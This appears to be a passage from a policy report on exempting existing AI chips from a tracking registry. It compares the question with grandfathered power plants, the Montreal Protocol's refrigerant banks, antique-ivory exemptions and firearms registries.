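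The exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13 percent of the year. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the additional sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage annually. They had estimated up to $65 billion in their working paper, so the cost to society is much less certain than the effect on retirements.

The effect seems to fade sooner for goods with shorter lives. Stavins describes a study by the economist Howard Gruenspecht of the 1981 emission standards for new cars. The standards reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, as drivers kept older cars longer, and carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards. After six years, emissions were lower. Power plants are an extreme case because owners can keep repairing them for decades.

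AI chips are closer to cars in this respect. The dispute about emissions also matters less for chips, because they do not become harder to track as they age. The important figure for a register is the number of exempt chips still in use. The power plant studies mostly suggest that exemption would keep more of them in use, and how many more depends on how expensive it is to comply.

### When an owner would keep an H100

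An owner keeps an old chip as long as running it costs less, for the same output, than buying a new one, running it and complying with the rule:

r < (k + n + c) / q

Here r is the old chip's running cost per year, k is the new chip's purchase price spread over its working life, n is the new chip's running cost, c is the yearly cost of compliance, and q is the number of old chips whose work the new one can do. Rearranging this gives the compliance cost above which the owner keeps the old chip:

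c > qr − k − n

For an H100 and Nvidia's newer B300, q is about 3.4 if TPP is the measure of output. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B300 at up to 1,400, and servers and cooling roughly double both figures. American industrial customers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At that price, an H100 running all year uses about $980 of electricity and a B300 about $1,960. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CNBC in 2024 that Blackwell chips, which include the B300, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. If a B300 costs $40,000 and lasts four years, k is $10,000 a year.

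Doing one B300's work on H100s therefore costs about $3,300 a year in electricity, while buying and running the B300 costs about $12,000. The break-even compliance cost, above which the owner keeps the H100s, is minus $8,600. The owner would therefore keep them even if complying were free, and the exemption makes no difference to the decision. More exact prices would be unlikely to change this, because replacement would pay for itself only if electricity cost at least 58 cents per kilowatt-hour or a B300 did the work of at least 12 H100s.

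If the data center has no power to spare, however, each B300 must replace two H100s. It does the work of 3.4 H100s, so the owner gains the output of 1.4. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour around the clock, that gain is worth about $24,500 a year. After paying $10,000 a year for the new chip, the owner still gains from the swap unless compliance costs more than about $14,500 per chip per year. At $1 an hour, that limit drops to about $2,300. Money from selling the H100s would raise both limits.

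An annual inventory and a software location check would probably cost a large data center far less than $2,300 per chip. By contrast, pollution controls such as scrubbers made up 20 to 27 percent of the capital cost of a new coal unit, according to estimates cited by Bialek and colleagues. The same share of a $40,000 chip would be $8,000 to $10,800. A tracking rule should therefore give lawful owners much less reason to keep old chips in use than New Source Review gave power companies to keep old plants running.

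Buyers who want to avoid tracking would pay extra for a chip that the rule does not cover, because registering one could lead to its seizure or cut off their supply. A cloud company that replaces its H100s will usually sell them, and the highest bidder may be one of these buyers. The exempt chips can then keep working for their new owner, whereas a coal boiler stops polluting when its owner scraps it.

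### Limiting the exemption

An expiry date is the simplest remedy for what went wrong with power plants. Regulators eventually imposed other rules on the old plants, such as limits on mercury, but Revesz and Jack Lienke note in Power Magazine that this took two more decades and several lawsuits after Congress set new deadlines in 1990. If an exemption for AI chips ended after three years, owners would have had time to use what they bought, and newer chips would by then probably provide nearly all of the world's computing power. Regulators have used similar deadlines for retrofitting trucks. The premium on exempt chips should also shrink as the expiry date approaches, at least among buyers who intend to comply.

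But owners would have good reason to lobby for an extension, and the authority would have trouble enforcing the deadline if it did not know where the chips were. It would be better to exempt old chips only from technical requirements, such as built-in location verification, and to make their owners declare them from the start.

The cut-off date matters as much as the expiry date. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* argues that companies are likely to adjust ahead of a regulation when large capital expenditures are involved. Buyers of AI chips could do this by ordering early. A government can avoid the rush by exempting only chips delivered before it announced the rule, though this would disadvantage buyers whose earlier orders had not yet arrived. Sellers might still pass off new chips as old, as ivory dealers have done with tusks, so the authority would need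 delivery records or serial numbers to check.

Ending the exemption when an owner upgrades a chip would repeat the quarrel over routine maintenance at power plants. Data centers routinely replace failed parts, and regulators would have to decide whether a server with four new chips out of eight still counted as old. Treating a firmware update as an upgrade would be worse, because owners could keep their exemption by refusing security fixes. Regulators could avoid much of this by attaching the exemption to each chip's serial number, so that a replacement chip would count as new and other work on the server would not affect the exemption.

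Ending the exemption when a chip is sold amounts to a transfer trigger for the existing stock, with the same weaknesses. It would at least stop owners from lawfully selling an untracked chip to a buyer who wants it because it is untracked. Companies could get around the rule by selling the subsidiary that owns the chips, so it would need to count a change in control of that subsidiary as a sale.

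Size thresholds exempt small owners, for whom paperwork is most expensive relative to what they own. The sulfur rules began in 1977 with utility boilers above 73 megawatts, extended to commercial and industrial boilers above 29 megawatts in 1984, and went down to 2.9 megawatts in 1989. A chip rule could likewise start with the largest holdings. But a permanent threshold would exempt many of the smaller firms that most smuggled chips pass through, and other owners could split their holdings to stay below it.

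Congress moved away from exempting older plants in 1990, when it created a market in sulfur dioxide permits that covered both old and new plants. Stavins recommends this kind of rule because it gives owners no regulatory reason to prefer old equipment. A duty to declare every AI chip, regardless of age, would likewise give owners no regulatory reason to prefer old chips. If declaring each chip cost the same, the rule would slightly favor replacement, since an owner would have to declare 3.4 H100s to get the output of one B300.

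## Servicing and disposal of exempt equipment under the Montreal Protocol

A government that exempts old equipment can still regulate its repair and disposal. Old refrigerators and air conditioners are the best-documented case. Many contain gases that destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol ended most production of those gases without requiring anyone to give up the equipment.

### What the treaty left out

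The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in cooling systems, aerosols and foams, and three halons, used to put out fires. Governments later added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs and damage the ozone layer less, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but warm the climate.

The treaty limits how much of each gas a country produces and consumes. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a gas counts when it enters the market rather than when it escapes years later. Article 1 excludes any gas inside a manufactured product, unless the product is a container for transporting or storing it. CFC-12 is therefore controlled in a cylinder but not in a refrigerator. The European Union ended most CFC production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, while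 developing countries had until 2010. A refrigerator from 1990 could lawfully keep running after all of those dates, even if it leaked.

The gas in existing equipment is called the bank. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) estimates that in the 1990s up to 90 percent of new CFC-11 and CFC-12 went into banks. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls leaks from banks a major gap in the treaty's strategy.

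Controlling production was more practical than controlling equipment, because there were few factories and many refrigerators. In 1998 Russia alone had half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund, granted $31.3 million toward closing the Russian plants. GEF puts the cost at 20 cents per kilogram, weighted by the damage each gas does to ozone. Collecting gas from old equipment costs far more.

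### How a bank runs down

The size of a bank follows a simple equation:

next year's bank = this year's bank + additions − releases − destruction

Additions are new gas put into equipment, and releases are mostly leaks. CFC-11, most of which is now in insulating foam, can serve as an example. Lickley and colleagues' projections imply that its bank would release about 1.32 million tonnes between 2020 and 2100 if nobody destroyed any of it. Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, put the leak rate at about 3 percent a year. Together these figures suggest a bank of about 1.45 million tonnes in 2020. With no additions and no destruction, the first year looks like this:

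1,450,000 + 0 − 43,500 − 0 = 1,406,500 tonnes

At that rate, half the gas is still in the bank after 23 years. If governments destroyed 50,000 tonnes a year, they would empty the bank in about 21 years and keep roughly 70 percent of the gas out of the air.

Additions to the bank may not have been zero. In 2018, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that unreported production had added about 140,000 tonnes to the bank, more than three years' worth of leaks.

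According to a 2020 paper, destroying all CFC banks in 2000 would have prevented emissions equivalent to 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century, of which 25 billion had been emitted by 2020. It would also have brought the recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer forward from 2080 to 2067. These figures are upper limits, since nobody could have collected all of the gas.

### Why the estimates differ

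Researchers have estimated the banks in two main ways. The top-down method subtracts total emissions from total reported production. Scientists infer emissions from the gas's concentration in the air and how long it lasts there. The bottom-up method counts the equipment sold and applies a leak rate to each type.

The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) used the bottom-up approach in a 2005 report with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The report's bank estimates were much larger than the top-down estimates the World Meteorological Organization was using at the time.

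Lickley and colleagues explain most of the gap in a 2020 paper. The top-down method takes a small difference between two large totals, which magnifies any error in either. If companies made 5 percent more CFC-11 than they reported, the bank in 2011 was about 50 percent larger than the top-down estimate. If they made 10 percent more, it was about twice as large. The assumed lifetime of the gas in the air matters even more. With a lifetime of 45 years, the CFC-11 bank would have been empty by 2010, but with lifetimes averaging 63 years, it would still have held nearly a million tonnes.

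Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods and treated production as uncertain. Their estimates of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 banks were somewhat larger than TEAP's, partly because they concluded that companies had made about 13 percent more CFC-11 than earlier assessments assumed. In the 2022 paper, the estimated shortfall in reported production ranged from 9 percent for CFC-12 to 50 percent for one of the halons, though errors in that halon's assumed lifetime could explain part of its shortfall.

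In its 2019 estimate, TEAP also assumed that owners dismantle equipment at a fixed age. Lickley and colleagues thought it more realistic to spread dismantling over many years. When they tested a fixed age, their estimate of the CFC-11 bank rose by about 25 percent and their estimate of the CFC-12 bank fell, so this assumption does not explain why their totals are higher than TEAP's.

The size of the bank also matters for enforcement. In their 2020 analysis, leaks from old equipment could account for CFC-11 emissions through 2012 but not for the later increase, which supported the suspicion that someone was still making the gas. In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (2021), Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues then found that CFCs probably survive in the air for less time than previously thought, which makes the inferred emissions larger and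 leaves more of them unexplained.

### Rules for repair and disposal

National governments have set most of the rules for the banks. TEAP's *Decision XXXV/11 Task Force Report on Life Cycle Refrigerant Management* (2024) describes their approaches. In the United States, section 608 of the Clean Air Act prohibits deliberately releasing refrigerant, and technicians need a certificate to open a refrigerant circuit. If a small appliance reaches a landfill or scrap yard with refrigerant still inside, the operator must remove the gas. Owners may put recovered gas back into their own equipment, but they generally can't sell it until a certified company has cleaned and tested it. A 2020 law also directs the EPA to promote the reuse of HFCs.

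The European Union likewise requires technicians to be certified and to recover the gas, and requires logbooks for equipment. It also banned servicing equipment with new HCFCs from January 2010 and with recycled ones from January 2015. Owners could keep running an old air conditioner until it leaked too much to work. For larger refrigeration systems that use the HFCs with the strongest warming effect, the EU banned refilling with new gas from 2020 but allows recycled gas until 2030. Rules adopted in 2024 added further limits on new HFCs for servicing.

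A refilling ban gives owners a reason to fix leaks or replace equipment, but a complete ban also makes the recovered gas worthless. TEAP points out that this weakens the incentive to recover it. The ten years in which only recycled HFCs are legal should delay that problem, because recovered gas can then be sold without competition from new gas.

Recovery duties have had disappointing results. Japan has required owners of commercial cooling equipment to recover the refrigerant since 2001, but for more than ten years they recovered less than 40 percent of it at disposal. The government responded with direct penalties, which took effect in 2020. Japanese law now bans collecting old commercial equipment that still contains refrigerant without a certificate from whoever is disposing of it. Building contractors must check for such equipment before a demolition and keep a copy of their findings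 for three years.

According to TEAP, bans on releasing refrigerant are hard to enforce because releases are difficult to detect and it is often unclear who should be looking for them. Recovery also takes time, and the second half of the gas usually comes out much more slowly than the first. When new refrigerant is cheap, a technician loses money by recovering the old gas. Recovery works best where the gas rarely passes from one party to another, as in garages and in companies that own many refrigerators.

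Some governments pay for refrigerant to be destroyed. Norway taxes HFC imports according to their warming effect and refunds the tax to anyone who has the gas destroyed. The 2022 rate was 766 kroner per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 1,100 kroner per kilogram for HFC-134a, a common car refrigerant. Claimants must document the amount and composition of the gas but don't have to prove that anyone paid the tax. New Zealand's scheme pays NZ$25 per kilogram, and more for large quantities, yet the country recovers only an estimated 11 percent of the refrigerant in discarded equipment. Payment evidently isn't enough to get most of the gas recovered when it is scattered among many small owners. TEAP did not have the data to say whether recovery is cost-effective overall.

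Halons needed a different approach because some users had no good substitute. In 1992, countries in the treaty agreed to encourage recovering and recycling halons for remaining needs, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The organizations that store and redistribute the recycled halons are also called halon banks. According to Lickley and colleagues' 2022 paper, halons still account for 46 percent of the ozone-destroying potential of all banked gases. The halons are all in fire extinguishers, so they are easier to recover than gas in foam.

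Many countries still do not know what used and unwanted gases they have. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/2* (2024) refers to a fund that helps countries inventory them. IGSD's *National Plans for Lifecycle Refrigerant Management* (2026) is a guide to turning such inventories into plans with budgets. This work would have been more useful in the 1990s, when the banks held much more CFC.

### New CFCs sold as recycled

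The exemptions for old gas also gave smugglers cover. In 1992 the parties to the treaty stopped counting imports of used gas toward a country's consumption limit, although UNEP's *Decision IV/24* still required countries to report them. The United States banned new production from 1996 but let people sell and use CFCs made earlier. According to Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*, this was meant to help owners of 130 million cars whose air conditioners needed the gas. The United States also taxed new and imported CFCs, but not those recovered and recycled within the country. Importers could therefore avoid the quota by passing off new gas as recycled, and sellers could also avoid the tax by claiming that it had been recycled in the United States.

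Smugglers made large profits. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a report from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that has run undercover investigations of the trade, cites CFC-12 prices of $2 per kilogram in China and $35 in Europe. US authorities estimated that smugglers brought in 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of it in 1994 and 1995. Industry analysts estimated Europe's black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

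Much of the early supply came from Russia. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from there. The claim that they were recycled was implausible, because Russia was still making new CFCs and gave nobody a reason to recover old ones. The gas went to Britain, supposedly on its way to Latin America or the Caribbean, and ended up in the United States.

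The German company Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years. It told buyers that the gas was recycled from German military stockpiles. In 1997 a Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested. The gas contained no impurities, so it could not have been recycled. But sellers could easily get around a purity test. A Chinese trader told EIA's investigators that some customers asked his company to make the gas less pure, and another company offered fake recycling certificates. According to a Singapore broker, smugglers in South Africa put new CFCs into mining refrigeration equipment, took them out again and sold them to the United States as recycled.

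American authorities set up a joint task force in 1995, and the EPA began requiring importers of used CFCs to document where the gas came from. Between 1998 and mid-2003, courts convicted 119 defendants, including those who pleaded guilty. The authorities seized about 900 tonnes of CFCs, a small amount compared with what had already entered the country. *Black Market CFCs/HCFCs and You*, an official flyer, warned dealers that knowingly possessing smuggled gas was a crime and that they should be able to describe how they had checked their supplies.

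In 1997 the parties agreed to require licenses for imports and exports. EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) notes that the licenses cover used, recycled and reclaimed gases as well as new ones. The EU later banned the sale and use of CFCs and halons except for some essential purposes, so sellers could no longer pass off most of the gas as legal by falsely claiming it was recycled. Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, according to UNEP, and China agreed to close its plants by 2007 in return for international funding.

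EIA credits American prosecutions and the European ban with much of the decline. The closures probably mattered at least as much in the long run, because smugglers kept adapting while CFCs were cheap. Some stopped labeling their CFCs as recycled and labeled them as legal HCFCs instead, and others moved into developing countries.

### When an exempt chip becomes visible

Like refrigerators, AI chips need some servicing during their lives. Repairs, spare parts, firmware updates, resale and scrapping are opportunities to record an exempt chip. Recording it should not end the exemption. Otherwise, owners would avoid repairs and regulators would repeat the dispute over routine maintenance at power plants.

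Warranty repairs, new spare parts and firmware updates mostly depend on the maker. When a data center returns a failed H100, Nvidia or the server maker could report its serial number and the customer's address. The maker could also verify a chip's identity before releasing a firmware update. An owner who wants to avoid these checks can skip the update, take parts from dead servers or use an independent repair shop, but orders for parts may still expose that owner. California requires owners of large refrigeration systems to report how much refrigerant they buy each year, and uses the figures to estimate leaks. Similarly, a regulator should question a company that has declared 100 servers but buys enough replacement parts for 500.

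Resale and scrapping do not require the maker's help. The US rule for recovered refrigerant could be adapted to resale. A company could move old chips among its own data centers in the same country, but a sale to anyone else would have to go through a licensed dealer, who would record the serial number and the buyer. Scrapping could follow the rule for landfills, with the last business to handle a server checking whether anyone had recorded its chips as scrapped and, if not, doing so. Without that record, a register would gradually fill with chips that no longer exist, and a smuggler could put a scrapped chip's serial number on a working one.

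These duties would probably work better for resale than refrigerant recovery has worked in Japan or New Zealand. The small amount of gas in an old refrigerator is often worth less than the labor of removing it, while a used AI server can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Lawful buyers are likely to want proof of where a server came from at that price, but buyers who intend to smuggle it will not, so the duties would still miss many of the sales that matter most.

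The comparison fails in one important respect, because someone eventually has to refill a leaking air conditioner, while an AI chip can run for years without new parts or updates. If 5 percent of the exempt chips went through a repair, sale or other reported event each year, only about 14 percent would be on record after three years. The refilling ban also has no good equivalent for chips, since a chip keeps computing after its maker withdraws support.

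Because the chemicals leak into the air, scientists can also check reported production against atmospheric measurements. There is no comparable way to measure the world's total stock of chips, although a large data center's power use gives a rough idea of the chips inside.

One kilogram of CFC-12 is much like any other, so Taifun's customers could not easily tell where theirs came from. But the maker of an AI chip can use its serial number or cryptographic key to tell when it was made. This would make it harder for a seller to pass off a new chip as exempt old stock, if the buyer or the authority checks with the maker.

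## New ivory sold as exempt old stock

Ivory has no serial number, and a carving from a recently killed elephant can look just like one from the 1930s. CITES, the endangered species trade treaty, banned international trade in ivory in 1989, but many governments continued to allow sales of older pieces. This gave dealers a reason to pass off new ivory as old, much as smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled.

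### When a false claim of age pays

A false claim is profitable when exempt status adds more to the price than the false proof and the risk of detection cost:

g > c + pL

Here g is the price gap between exempt and banned goods, c is the cost of the false proof, p is the chance that someone tests the item, and L is what the seller loses if the test exposes the claim. Suppose a new carving would fetch $400 on the black market and $1,000 as an antique. If false papers cost $50 and a seller who is caught loses $5,000, the false claim is profitable as long as fewer than 11 percent of such pieces are tested.

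Governments can change each of these terms. Stricter rules of evidence raise c, and tests raise p. Closing the legal market shrinks g, because a certificate of age is worth little if nobody may sell the piece. Heavier penalties raise L but have very little effect when p is close to zero.

### Who had to prove the age of ivory

Under CITES, ivory acquired before the treaty covered the species can cross borders with a pre-Convention certificate. The exporting country's authority issues the certificate once it is satisfied about the acquisition date. African elephants came under the treaty in 1976, so a tusk's owner must produce evidence from half a century ago, and the importing country mostly relies on that authority's judgment.

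The European Union had a separate rule for sales among its members, which required sellers to have a government certificate for ivory acquired between 1947 and 1990, according to Manila Bulletin's *Illegal ivory openly sold across Europe* (2018). Worked ivory from before 1947 needed no certificate, so a seller could avoid the paperwork by calling a piece antique. In 2021, the European Commission began asking for certificates for antiques too.

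American law puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the exemption. The Endangered Species Act exempts antiques at least 100 years old, and a seller can support the claim with a qualified appraisal or a documented history, such as old family photographs. The seller does not have to provide a laboratory test. The cut-off moves forward every year. This makes little difference for ivory but would be a poor model for chips, since every chip would eventually become exempt.

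Hong Kong licensed dealers to sell the stock they held when the international ban began. The licenses recorded quantities of ivory rather than individual carvings, so a dealer who sold a piece without reporting it could replace it with a new one of the same weight. Legislators voted in 2018 to phase out the trade. Japan requires owners to register whole tusks before selling them, but not pieces cut from a tusk. For years it accepted a statement from a relative or acquaintance as evidence of a tusk's age, and it did not ask for radiocarbon dating or similarly objective proof until 2019.

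The British Ivory Act 2018 bans dealing in elephant ivory of any age, with a few exemptions. According to *Implementing the Ivory Act*, a consultation by the British environment ministry, Defra, the exemptions include objects from before 1947 that are less than 10 percent ivory by volume, musical instruments from before 1975 that are less than 20 percent ivory, and small portrait miniatures from before 1918. Most sellers register an item themselves. The *Ivory Act 2018* (2018) requires the owner's name and address, a description, a photograph showing any distinguishing features and, for these exemptions, a declaration. WTO's *Items made of or containing ivory* describes this registration as instantaneous, while an exemption certificate for an outstandingly valuable work from before 1918 can take up to 35 working days. Registration costs £20 and a certificate costs £250, according to *Declare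 ivory you intend to sell or hire out*, a government guide.

A false British declaration would therefore be quick and cheap to make. The safeguards are the narrow exemptions and the record of the seller's name and a photograph of the item. A buyer can ask the authority for the photographs and details on file. *Buy or hire an ivory item* explains that most items need a new registration each time someone sells them.

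### What radiocarbon dating found

Nuclear weapons tests nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the early 1960s, and it has been falling since. Elephants take in carbon-14 through the plants they eat, so the level in a layer of ivory indicates when that layer grew. To calibrate the method, Cerling, Barnette and colleagues (2016), in *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations*, measured 14 elephant hairs collected between 2001 and 2013. The relationship was almost a straight line:

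year = (11.09197 − F) / 0.0049928

F is the carbon-14 level relative to a standard. A tusk with a value of 1.05 dates to early 2011, so if customs officers had seized it in early 2013, the elephant would have been dead for about two years. The same value could in principle match an earlier date, when carbon-14 levels were still rising to their 1960s peak. Cerling and colleagues ruled this out by comparing the inner and outer layers of some tusks.

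The campaign group Avaaz used radiocarbon dating to test Europe's antiques exemption. Its partner, Earth League International, bought 109 pieces of ivory in 10 countries, all advertised as older than 1947 or with no age given, and Oxford University dated them. According to Earth League International's *Operation OX*, 74.3 percent were illegal "fake antique" ivory. About one piece in five came from an elephant alive in the 1990s or later. Every piece from Bulgaria, Spain and Italy was illegal.

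The buyers chose a varied set of pieces rather than a random sample, so these percentages do not describe the whole European market. "Fake antique" is also a loose term for a piece whose seller made no claim about its age, although selling a piece from after 1947 without a certificate was still illegal. Published accounts also disagree on the share from after 1947, and BBC Wildlife Magazine's *The legal sale of ivory* (2018) puts it at just over 47 percent. Even at that share, a lot of newer ivory was being sold under the exemption.

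Cerling and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the trade by dating 231 specimens from 14 ivory seizures of at least half a ton each, made between 2002 and 2014. About 90 percent came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure, and only one specimen was more than six years old. Large smuggled shipments evidently contained very little old stock. The researchers did not trace how the ivory would have been sold, but any that reached a legal market would have needed a false history.

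In *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles*, Cerling, Brown and colleagues (2022) dated tusks from four seizures made between 2017 and 2019. Three of the seizures contained recent ivory. In the fourth, from Uganda, nine of the 11 samples were more than 30 years old, and some tusks carried inventory marks from a government stockpile in Burundi that officials had supposedly kept in sealed containers since 1989.

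The marks made the theft traceable, but nobody noticed it for years. The dating also cast doubt on the original inventory. A CITES representative had concluded in 1989 that most of the 84 tons was old, but the nine samples came from elephants killed between 1985 and 1988. Much of the stockpile may have been recently poached when officials catalogued it.

### Whether legal sales increased poaching

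Passing off new ivory as old harms elephants only if it leads to more poaching. In principle, legal ivory could reduce poaching by taking customers away from illegal sellers. *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) describes two ways legal sales can have the opposite effect. They can raise demand by making it more respectable to buy ivory, and they can lower the cost of supplying illegal ivory by making it easier to disguise. Whether poaching rises or falls depends on the relative size of these effects.

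Hsiang and Sekar tested this using a 2008 sale in which four African governments sold 62 tons of stockpiled ivory to China and 45 tons to Japan. They measured poaching as the share of elephants found dead at a site that were killed by poachers. They used annual data from 77 sites in 38 countries between 2003 and 2013 and looked for a sudden change when CITES announced the sale. They estimated that poaching jumped by about 66 percent, and found that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 percent.

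The advisers to CITES's monitoring programs rejected the result in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They said poaching rose from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009. They thought the 2008 jump appeared because Hsiang and Sekar gave a site with two carcasses as much weight as one with hundreds. They also suggested other causes, such as the financial crisis and cheaper shipping.

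In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) replied that they had examined 16 possible causes and found that none changed suddenly in 2008. The fall in shipping costs, for instance, came in 2009. They also said that weighting the sites correctly gave almost the same answer.

*To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, by Do, Levchenko and Ma, examined the weighting and found the jump only at small sites. Seven large sites, averaging more than 50 carcasses a year, accounted for just over half of all the elephants recorded as poached, and poaching at large sites followed its earlier trend. At a site with three carcasses, recording one more of them as poached can raise the measured rate from one third to two thirds. The paper also found that reclassifying seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses from 2008 made the jump statistically insignificant.

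They also found no marked change in ivory prices that year, but this is limited evidence because higher demand raises prices while easier smuggling lowers them, and the two effects could cancel out. The estimate's sensitivity to seven carcasses is a stronger objection. The 2008 sale may have increased poaching, but the data do not establish a global jump of 66 percent.

There is better evidence that dealers used legal ivory to disguise illegal ivory. China required a photo identity card for any legal carving larger than a trinket. The journalist Bryan Christy, quoted by Hsiang and Sekar, reported in 2012 that dealers sold carvings but kept the cards to use for smuggled pieces. Many carvings looked alike in the tiny photographs, and the cards acquired resale value.

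### Three remedies

Requiring sellers to prove that a piece is old spares the authority from proving that it is new. The rule is only as reliable as the evidence the authority accepts. Japan's experience suggests that a witness statement is too weak, while a radiocarbon test for every piece would cost more than many small carvings are worth. A strict standard of proof also excludes honest owners who inherited a piece without papers.

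A closed list limits the exemption to items that owners register by a deadline. After that, an unlisted item is illegal to sell no matter how old it is, so lying about its age no longer helps the seller. Congress similarly closed the register of privately owned machine guns to new guns in 1986. The Chinese cards and the Burundi stockpile suggest three conditions for a closed list. Each entry must match exactly one item, the authority must cancel the entry when the item is destroyed or exported, and someone must check the items before the list closes and again later.

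A government can also ban trade but let people keep what they own. Britain has largely done this, and China closed its domestic market at the end of 2017. Mongabay's *New research measures impacts of China's elephant ivory trade ban* (2018) describes surveys in which the share of Chinese consumers who said they had bought ivory in the past year fell from 31 percent before the ban to 14 percent after it. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit to an illegal purchase, and 18 percent of regular travelers reported buying ivory abroad. Shi, Xu and Zhou (2024), in *No Trade, No Killing*, associated the ban with a 50 percent drop in poaching and found no last-minute rush of smuggling. Their study is open to the same doubts as Hsiang and Sekar's because it compares poaching before and after a single event, but in this case the fall in reported purchases is consistent with the result.

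Of the three, a trade ban leaves the least room for false claims. It is also the most expensive for owners, who lose the resale value of their property. That loss may be acceptable for carvings, but a ban on selling used AI chips would make cloud companies scrap working equipment or keep it longer.

### Proving the age and history of a chip

A chip's age is much easier to prove than ivory's, because the maker has a record of when the chip was produced. Checking that record costs almost nothing, so it could be part of every lawful sale. In the formula, p would then be close to 1, and a false claim of age would be profitable only if the buyer was complicit.

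The cut-off should be a date that the maker can confirm, such as production or first delivery, rather than the date of the latest sale. Setting it before the announcement would prevent a rush of early orders. It would also stop suppliers from adding new chips to the exempt stock while the list was still open, as poachers may have added new ivory to the Burundi stockpile.

But an H100 made in 2023 and diverted to China in 2024 would pass any test of age, as the stolen Burundi tusks would have. An exemption based on age alone could therefore make a diverted chip lawful to sell. To prevent this, the regulator must also check the chip's resale papers. It would compare the maker's first customer with later invoices, and check whether each export had the license it needed and whether anyone had reported the shipment missing.

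Many honest owners could not document every sale, so requiring a complete chain of invoices would penalize companies that bought used servers in good faith. As a reasonable compromise, the regulator could accept proof of the latest purchase together with a match in the maker's records, unless the serial number belongs to a shipment under investigation. It could review large lots more fully, much as Britain asks for more proof for its most valuable ivory. Some diverted chips would still get through, particularly if nobody had noticed they were missing.

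Refurbished boards are another reason to attach the exemption to each AI chip, because repairs can combine parts of different ages. A server, its circuit board and the AI chips on that board can each have their own serial number. Britain has a similar rule for restored antiques. According to *Dealing in items containing ivory or made of ivory*, ivory added after the relevant date must come from an elephant killed before 1975 and be used only for restoration. The regulator would check the chips in a refurbished server rather than the server's label, and the refurbisher would report which chips it had moved or replaced.

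Chips without attestation keys are harder to check. Nvidia introduced its current attestation system with the H100, so inspectors probably cannot verify the identity of many older chips, such as the A100, remotely. They would have to compare markings on the hardware with the maker's records and the owner's papers. A closed list is especially useful for these models. If two owners claim the same serial number, at least one claim is wrong. The exempt chips of a given model also cannot outnumber those the maker produced before the cut-off, a limit that nobody could calculate for antique ivory.

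Suppose a maker produced 500,000 chips of an old model and owners list 420,000 of them by the deadline. The other 80,000 may have been scrapped or diverted, or their owners may have missed the notice. Once the list closes, anyone who wants to sell an unlisted chip has to explain where it came from. The regulator would still need to audit the 420,000, because a correct serial number on a form does not prove that the owner has the chip.

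All of this requires the maker's cooperation. The US government can probably get production records from Nvidia or AMD, but is unlikely to get them from Huawei. For Huawei's chips, a foreign regulator would have to rely on purchase papers and inspections, as ivory regulators mostly did.

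## Compulsory declaration and the record of firearms registries

A closed list of exempt chips is useful only if owners put their chips on it. Some will declare their chips so they can resell them later, but a government that wants the whole stock on record has to make declaration compulsory. Malaysia is preparing a limited declaration requirement for data centers. Canada and several American states have tried to register guns that people already owned, and the share registered has ranged from a few percent to most of those guns.

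### Who would report, and what

Most proposals for a chip registry start with the sellers. Cheng (2024), in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, considered a US scheme in which chip companies register with BIS and sellers report transfers. According to Convergence Analysis, the research group that published the report, registering the chip companies would need the cooperation of only two or three firms, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market. To require reports of sales between foreign companies, the US would have to drastically expand the foreign direct product rule. BIS would also need money that only Congress can provide.

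*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that producers, sellers and resellers report transfers of new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers report their production and sales to an international body. Like other rules triggered by a transfer, these schemes would miss chips that stay with their current owners.

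To cover existing chips, the duty to declare has to fall on whoever holds them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assign it to owners or data center operators. They think governments could set up a registry of chips in less than a year, assuming political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

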